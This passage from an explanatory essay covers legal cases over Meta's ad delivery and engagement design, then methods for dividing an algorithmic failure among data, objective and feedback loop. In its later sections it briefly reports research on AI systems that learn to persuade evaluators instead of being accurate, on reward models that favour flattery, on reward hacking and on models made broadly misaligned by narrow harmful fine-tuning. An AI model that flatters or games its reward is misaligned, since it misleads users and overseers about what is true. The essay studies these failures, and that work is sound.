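Meta also claimed immunity under Section 230 because other companies had written the ads. Williams held that the section protects Meta only from claims over harms that originate in other people's content, and that the alleged harm came from how Meta steered the ads. If Meta showed the same ads to Black and white users at equal rates, the alleged harm would disappear, although every ad would still be online. Meta would have nothing to steer without the ads, but Williams agreed with an earlier D.C. ruling that this kind of connection is not enough for immunity.

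This is a better argument about delivery than the California one because it doesn't require pretending that the platform wrote part of the ad. But it comes from a trial judge, and Williams noted that neither the US Supreme Court nor D.C.'s highest court had ruled on the point.

Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar*, overstates the decision by writing that the court held this was "archetypal" discrimination. Williams called it an "archetypal allegation". Meta had until August 14, 2025, to answer the complaint. In September 2026, *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the plaintiff, still described the claims as allegations and mentioned no ruling on whether they were true.

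### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

European law recognizes *indirect discrimination*, which French law defines as an apparently neutral rule, criterion or practice that could put some people at a particular disadvantage. Statistics can create a presumption of discrimination, which the company has to rebut.

In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness advertised real vacancies on Facebook in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

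On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's Irish company "made prohibited discrimination on the grounds of gender" when it showed job ads to Dutch users, as translated in HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. An experiment had created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. According to the complainants' lawyers in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the Institute also gave Meta a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it.

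Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta also acknowledged using gender as one of many data points (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Bannor says the test showed differences by age too.

Meta has publicly defended itself by saying that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. This doesn't address the Dutch complaint, which was about delivery rather than targeting.

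The *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) of France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority, describes a test in which women made up 94% of those who saw an ad for a childcare job and men made up 85% of those who saw an ad for a pilot job. The authority concluded that these results created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination. Men lost chances at childcare jobs and women lost chances at pilot jobs, and women lost more if the pilot jobs paid better.

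The report doesn't name the platform, but Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) identifies it as Facebook and dates the decision to October 10, 2025. The decision is worded more firmly than the annual report. It states that the system "constitutes indirect discrimination", according to a translation in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The authority recommended that Meta take measures within three months to make its job ads non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the finding, and the authority's decisions are not binding. If a company ignores a recommendation, the authority can set another deadline and then publish a special report that names the company.

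### Scam ads

A German court has since ruled that an ad auction can make a platform responsible for the ads themselves. The case concerned fake ads and profiles that impersonated Finanzfluss, a financial education brand, and its co-founder Thomas Kehl. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that merely stores users' content isn't liable for it unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act quickly. Meta argued that it was a neutral host and that advertisers were responsible for content, targeting and placement.

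The Frankfurt Regional Court disagreed on September 16, 2026. As Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad after court loss*, the judges held that Meta's ad auction and feed ranking give it control over what users see, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption. They ordered Meta to stop distributing the fake ads, disclose how many views and how much revenue the ads generated, and pay damages. Meta could be fined up to €250,000 for each new violation. The judgment followed a full hearing but is not final.

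American courts have ruled the other way in similar cases. In March 2026, a federal judge in California cited Section 230 in dismissing a lawsuit against Meta over ads in which scammers impersonated financial professionals. The judge dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads, according to Law360's *Suddeth et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. In June, Judge George Russell III in Baltimore dismissed a suit over fraudulent property ads, also under Section 230, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

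These dismissals are compatible with the D.C. ruling. A fake property ad harms its victim through what it offers, and it would still be fraudulent if Meta showed it to people at random. The D.C. case is about who sees the college ads, not their wording. A harder case would arise if Meta's system showed scam ads to the people most likely to fall for them because those people were also the most likely to click.

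The German ruling is harder to reconcile with the American ones. The Frankfurt judges treated ranking as a reason to hold Meta responsible for the content it ranks, while Williams treated ranking and responsibility for content as separate issues.

### Trials over addictive design

Meta settled social media addiction lawsuits that seemed likely to test the engagement objective in court. Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict young people and had misrepresented the risks. Meta settled with them four days into the trial, and a judge approved the agreement, worth about $17 billion, on August 26, 2026 (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). Meta had settled the first federal test case in May, weeks before its trial was due to begin.

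So neither federal case produced a verdict on whether maximizing engagement harmed anyone. Even a verdict for the states might not have answered that question, because "addictive design" also includes features like endless scrolling, which can keep people on an app whatever its ranking system maximizes.

Meta's settlement includes daily time limits, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta settlement could reshape social media addiction litigation* (2026). The law firm Pearl Cohen says it also includes age checks and an independent auditor appointed for ten years. Time limits reduce how long teenagers spend with a feed but don't change how the feed ranks posts.

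Other claims continue. In August, the federal appeals court in San Francisco dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok, which had argued that Section 230 protected them from several of the addiction claims, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Tosses Appeals Of Orders Partly Denying Dismissal In Social Media MDL* (2026) reports. The states' settlement also leaves a large group of cases in California state courts unresolved, according to Clyde & Co's *Meta's Multi-State Social Media Addiction Settlement* (2026).

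### Why legal responsibility doesn't settle the technical cause

The discrimination cases mostly divide responsibility between the advertiser and the platform. Researchers also want to divide the platform's share among its data, its objective and its feedback loop, but the law seldom requires courts to do that.

The pilot ad reached an audience that was 85% male. The cause could have been misleading click records, a delivery rule that magnified a small real difference in interest, or the higher price of reaching women. All three would put women at the same disadvantage, so the statistics would create a presumption of indirect discrimination in each case. A California court would ask whether the system used gender, but a system that uses gender could have either of the first two faults.

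The burden of proof also lets a case end without an explanation. Meta lost in the Netherlands because it didn't rebut the presumption, and nobody had to show how the skew arose. The Institute said that learning from clicks could strengthen stereotypes, but the experiment had measured only who saw the ads. Placing the burden on a company that holds nearly all the evidence is reasonable, but engineers still don't learn what caused the skew. The French recommendation likewise asks for any measures that work, and the 2022 housing settlement set targets for Meta and let it choose the method.

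Immunity from liability doesn't show that an algorithm was harmless. The Baltimore suit ended because someone other than Meta had supplied the ads, which has no bearing on whether Meta's delivery system helped the fraudsters find victims.

A lawsuit could still help find the cause. If the D.C. case reaches discovery, the Equal Rights Center could ask for Meta's predicted response rates for Black and white users and the auction records for the same college ads. That evidence would show whether the skew was already in the predictions or arose in the auction.

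## How to divide a failure among data, objective and feedback loop

Even if a platform let researchers run any version of its system and measure the harm from each one exactly, they would still have to decide how to use those measurements to divide the harm among the data, the objective and the feedback loop.

### A failure with two causes

In a hypothetical example, a recommendation feed sometimes shows people misleading posts. Researchers run four versions of it and measure the share of recommendations that are misleading.

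| | No engagement objective | Engagement objective |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased data | 2% | 5% |
| Biased data | 4% | 15% |

Together, the biased data and the engagement objective raise the rate by 13 points. The data alone adds 2 points and the objective alone adds 3. The other 8 appear only when both are present, perhaps because the data slightly overrates some misleading posts and the objective then shows those posts to everyone.

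Fixing the data would cut the rate from 15% to 5%, and changing the objective instead would cut it to 4%. Someone could therefore blame the data for 77% of the rise or the objective for 85%, and both claims would be right, although the shares add up to 162%.

Epidemiologists often meet this problem. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains that the same case of heart disease can count toward smoking, inactivity and poor diet, so the risk factors' shares can total more than 100%. Vineis and Kriebel (2006), in *Causal models in epidemiology*, give an extreme example. People with a certain inherited enzyme deficiency become severely anemic if they eat fava beans, but neither the deficiency nor the beans alone cause symptoms. Removing either one would prevent every case, so each accounts for 100% of them.

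Some researchers subtract such a share from 100% to calculate how much is unexplained. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, reports that the major risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer have led people to say that the other 75% is not understood. By that reasoning, a doctor who knew only about the beans would think there was nothing left to learn about the anemia.

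How strong one cause appears also depends on how common the other is. G6PD deficiency, for example, looks harmless where nobody eats fava beans. In the invented feed, biased data adds 2 points without the engagement objective and 10 points with it, so the size of the data's effect depends on the objective.

Even the size of the combined effect depends on whether we add or multiply the separate effects. Biased data doubles the rate and the objective multiplies it by 2.5, so if the effects multiplied, we would expect 10% with both. That would leave 5 points to explain, rather than the 8 left by adding the effects. Vineis and Kriebel complain that many papers discuss this choice but give little detail about the mechanism that would justify it.

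### Averaging over every order

*Shapley values*, from game theory, are a popular way to get shares that add up to the whole failure. Each cause's share is the average of what it contributes when the causes are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Data adds | Objective adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 2 points | 11 points |
| Objective first | 10 points | 3 points |
| Average | 6 points | 7 points |

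Epidemiologists use the same idea. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, average the effect of removing a risk factor over the possible orders of removing all the factors. Their stroke example has ten risk factors, which can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so they use a random sample of those orders.

The average hides the interaction, because it gives each cause half of the 8 points that neither produces alone. Three very different systems can have the same Shapley values:

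| How the causes combine | Neither | Biased data only | Engagement objective only | Both | Shapley values (data, objective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They reinforce each other | 2% | 4% | 5% | 15% | 6, 7 |
| They add up | 2% | 8% | 9% | 15% | 6, 7 |
| Each is nearly enough alone | 2% | 12% | 13% | 15% | 6, 7 |

Fixing the data would bring the rate down to 5% in the top row, 9% in the middle row and 13% in the bottom row. Someone who knew only the Shapley values could not tell these cases apart, so researchers should publish all four measurements. They could also give the combination its own share, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes for diseases. In the top row, the shares would be 15% for the data, 23% for the objective and 62% for the two together.

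In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) designed a version of Shapley values for disputes like the one over PULSE. It divides a model's performance between the training examples and the algorithm. To do this, it compares the algorithm with a baseline algorithm that the researcher chooses. In one test, they trained a simple model to classify gender using 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people. The model was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. The method attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data.

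This answer to LeCun is less decisive than it looks because it depends on the baseline, an imaginary algorithm that is perfectly fair whatever data it gets. If the baseline had been an identical model, the algorithm's share would have been zero. The paper's example of a fair algorithm, one that gives everyone the same answer, isn't fair here, because it would be right about every man and wrong about every woman, or the reverse. Guessing at random would be fair. With a fair baseline, the algorithm's share is the average gap when the model learns from random subsets of the photographs. Most of those subsets would be about as lopsided as the full set, so the calculation doesn't test what balanced data would do.

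### Following a feedback loop over time

A feedback loop has no effect on the day a system starts, so measuring its effect takes a different kind of comparison. Suppose the researchers run the two versions of the feed with biased data for six months, along with a second copy of each that they never retrain on the records its own recommendations produce. The table gives invented rates of misleading recommendations.

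| | Engagement objective, with loop | Engagement objective, no loop | Other objective, with loop | Other objective, no loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 15% | 15% | 4% | 4% |
| Month 6 | 24% | 15% | 5% | 4% |

By month 6, the loop has added 9 points under the engagement objective and 1 point under the other one. The loop's share of the failure depends on the objective and on when the researchers measure it. All the copies have to run at the same time, since an election could change what people click on. A copy that never learned anything new would go out of date, so the researchers would have to give it fresh records from people whose feeds it doesn't control.

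Suppose the platform drops the engagement objective in month 6 but keeps the old log, and the rate falls from 24% to 12%. The rate would have been 5% if the platform had never used that objective. As in the second month of the warehouse ad, a test would attribute the extra 7 points to the data, although they come from the old objective's effect on the log.

Medicine has a similar difficulty. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a better diet can also lower blood pressure, so the benefit of treating blood pressure depends on whether people have already changed their diet. They handle this with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Such diagrams can't contain loops, but Vineis and Kriebel note that causal loops are common. For example, obesity causes heart disease, which then causes weight loss. One solution is to treat each month's data and model as separate items, so that January's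 model affects February's data, which affects February's model. This works only if the platform has kept its old logs and models.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in a model's performance among changes in the data. Applied to the feed, this method could show that the rate rose because the records changed. Showing that the feed itself changed the records would require the copies without a feedback loop.

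### Cause, remedy and blame

The largest cause is not always the best one to fix first. Suppose better data for the feed would cost $500,000, and giving up the engagement objective would cost $3 million in lost advertising. Fixing the data removes 10 points at $50,000 each, while changing the objective removes 11 points at about $273,000 each. The platform should probably fix the data first, even though the objective has the larger Shapley value. After that, changing the objective would remove only 3 more points, at $1 million each.

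A repair can also work when nobody knows the cause, as when Meta reduced racial skew by adjusting bids. Even when developers know the cause, it may not tell them what to do next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a language model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next.

Blame depends on what people knew and could have done. A developer whose supplier hid the flaws in a dataset may deserve less blame than one who ignored a warning, even if the first developer's system did more harm. A calculation that seems technical can also depend on a judgment about blame. For example, using a perfectly fair algorithm as the baseline makes sense only if we think the developer should have done that well, and experiments can't settle whether they should have.

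Suresh and Guttag's framework is more practical for choosing repairs. It lists seven sources of harm and links each to a step in building or using a model.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflects an unfair world | A model learns from news articles to associate "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | The data includes too few people of some kind | Records of a disease cover only patients sick enough to be tested |
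| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor proxy | Arrests stand in for crime, although police patrol some areas more |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that differ | A language tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for aggression |
| Learning bias | The objective or training method widens gaps | Private training reduces accuracy most for rare groups |
| Evaluation bias | The test data leaves people out | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two face benchmarks |
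| Deployment bias | People use the model for something else | Courts use predictions of future crime to decide the length of sentences |

The framework's closest category to a harmful objective is learning bias. It classifies a badly chosen target as measurement bias, and therefore as a data problem, though others dispute that. The framework does not list feedback separately, but feedback can make measurement bias worse. For example, managers who watch one factory more closely may find more mistakes there and then watch it even more.

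The framework helps rule out repairs that won't work, such as collecting more examples to fix a poor proxy. It also allows for repairs that don't target the source of the failure. For example, learning bias often does the most harm to people who are rare in the data, so adding more data about them can help even when the training method is at fault. The framework only suggests what to test, and doesn't measure how much each source contributes.

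### Objectives made from data

A reward model is difficult to classify because it is an objective built from data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists human judgments, AI-written labels and automatic checks as sources for such rewards. When the reward comes from human judgments, changing those judgments changes both the data and the objective, so a failure can't be divided between the two.

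The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to human evaluators but no more accurate. We could call this bad data, because the evaluators made mistakes, or a bad objective, because the training rewarded approval instead of accuracy. Changing one step at a time is more useful than choosing between these labels. Giving the evaluators more time to check the answers would test the role of their judgments, and training less strongly on the same reward would test the role of optimization.

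### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Sometimes the reward is correct and the system still learns the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program usually ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

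This is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from cases where the designers specified the wrong goal. One way to tell them apart is to apply the original reward to the bad behavior. A program that misses the coin scores zero, so the CoinRun reward counts this as a failure. When a reward model scores a flattering answer above an honest one, the reward itself is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur together.

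In CoinRun, every record of the reward was accurate too, but in every training level, reaching the coin also meant reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less frequent, which is good evidence that the choice of data was part of the cause.

But changing the objective can also help. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000, a program that always runs to the end can still average 9.99 points out of 10, so correcting it would add only 0.01 points to the average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimizes the worst *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible score. In the unusual level, this program's regret is the full 10 points. The paper shows that goal misgeneralization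 can occur when training comes close to maximizing the average reward, but not when it comes close to minimizing the worst regret. In simple grid games, existing methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the best policy. These methods still need at least one level in which the coin and the end are in different places.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments suggests that the learning method can also contribute to a failure, alongside data, objective and feedback loop. They trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fit the training data and the reward equally well, so the preference for color probably came from what this kind of network learns most easily.

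A feedback loop can also expose a wrong goal. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a program earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the program is clumsy, chopping as fast as it can works well. Once it becomes skillful, the same behavior destroys the forest, and the program earns almost nothing for a long time. The reward stayed the same, but the program's improving skill changed the conditions it was learning from.

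### Tracing behavior back through training

Training a large model four times is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate causes from a single training run. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate how a finished model would differ if one stage of its training had not happened. They follow the effect of each update in that stage through all the later updates, then add up these effects.

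The researchers checked the estimates by retraining models with a stage left out. For a model that detects toxic comments, the correlation between the estimates and the real results was 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the stage. For a model trained on photographs of celebrities, it was 0.55 for the first stage and 0.84 for the last. The effects of early stages are generally harder to estimate because small errors can grow as training continues. In another test of the comment model, skipping the three stages that scored highest made it rely less on words about race, gender or religion.

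Adding up the effects ignores interactions. In the invented feed, removing the biased data prevents 10 points of harm and removing the engagement objective prevents 11. These add up to 21 points, more than the total of 15. Each stage also combines data with training settings, so a high score for a stage doesn't show which of them was responsible. Despite the paper's title, the score measures an effect rather than blame. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a diagnostic tool, and it is not yet known whether it will work on large models.

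Other methods examine single responses or individual training examples. *TuCo* (2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributed to a single response. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful examples, as the models trained on insecure code did. They estimated each example's influence, filtered the examples by that estimate and retrained the models. The misalignment became much stronger or much weaker depending on which examples they kept.

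That is better evidence than a score alone. Blank and colleagues, by contrast, removed the examples that seemed most responsible for sycophancy and failed to reduce it. However, scores from one family of models worked less well on another. An example's influence therefore depends partly on the model that learns from it, and so does the share of a failure that can be attributed to the data. The choice of attribution method matters too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that how much different kinds of methods agree changes little with the model or dataset, so testing on more datasets probably won't settle their disagreements.

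### Does a fault have a location?

Some critics think the search for a faulty part is a mistake. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, argues that "we aren't 'locating' problems, we're creating them", and uses an example from the communications scholar Mike Ananny. The University of Southern California used software to monitor students during online exams and flag possible cheating. A task force that Ananny was asked to join confirmed that the software made more errors with dark-skinned students.

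The fault could have been in the software's training data or models. It could also have been in the assumption that every student has a quiet room, in teachers who trusted the flags, or in a university that relied on large classes and very little staff time. Ananny argues that how people see an error affects who has a legitimate claim to fix it. If everyone calls the error a data problem, the vendor will update its software, and the university may never ask whether it should be using that software.

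An experiment can compare only the parts somebody thought to change, as the objection says, and a two-by-two table of data and objective leaves out class size. But the difference in error rates existed before anyone tried to explain it, and each explanation suggests a repair the university could try. It could ask the vendor to train on more photographs of dark-skinned people, turn off the detection of background noise, require teachers to review every flag, or set exams that don't need monitoring. Dropping the software would end its errors, but the university would then have to find out how much cheating the software had prevented.
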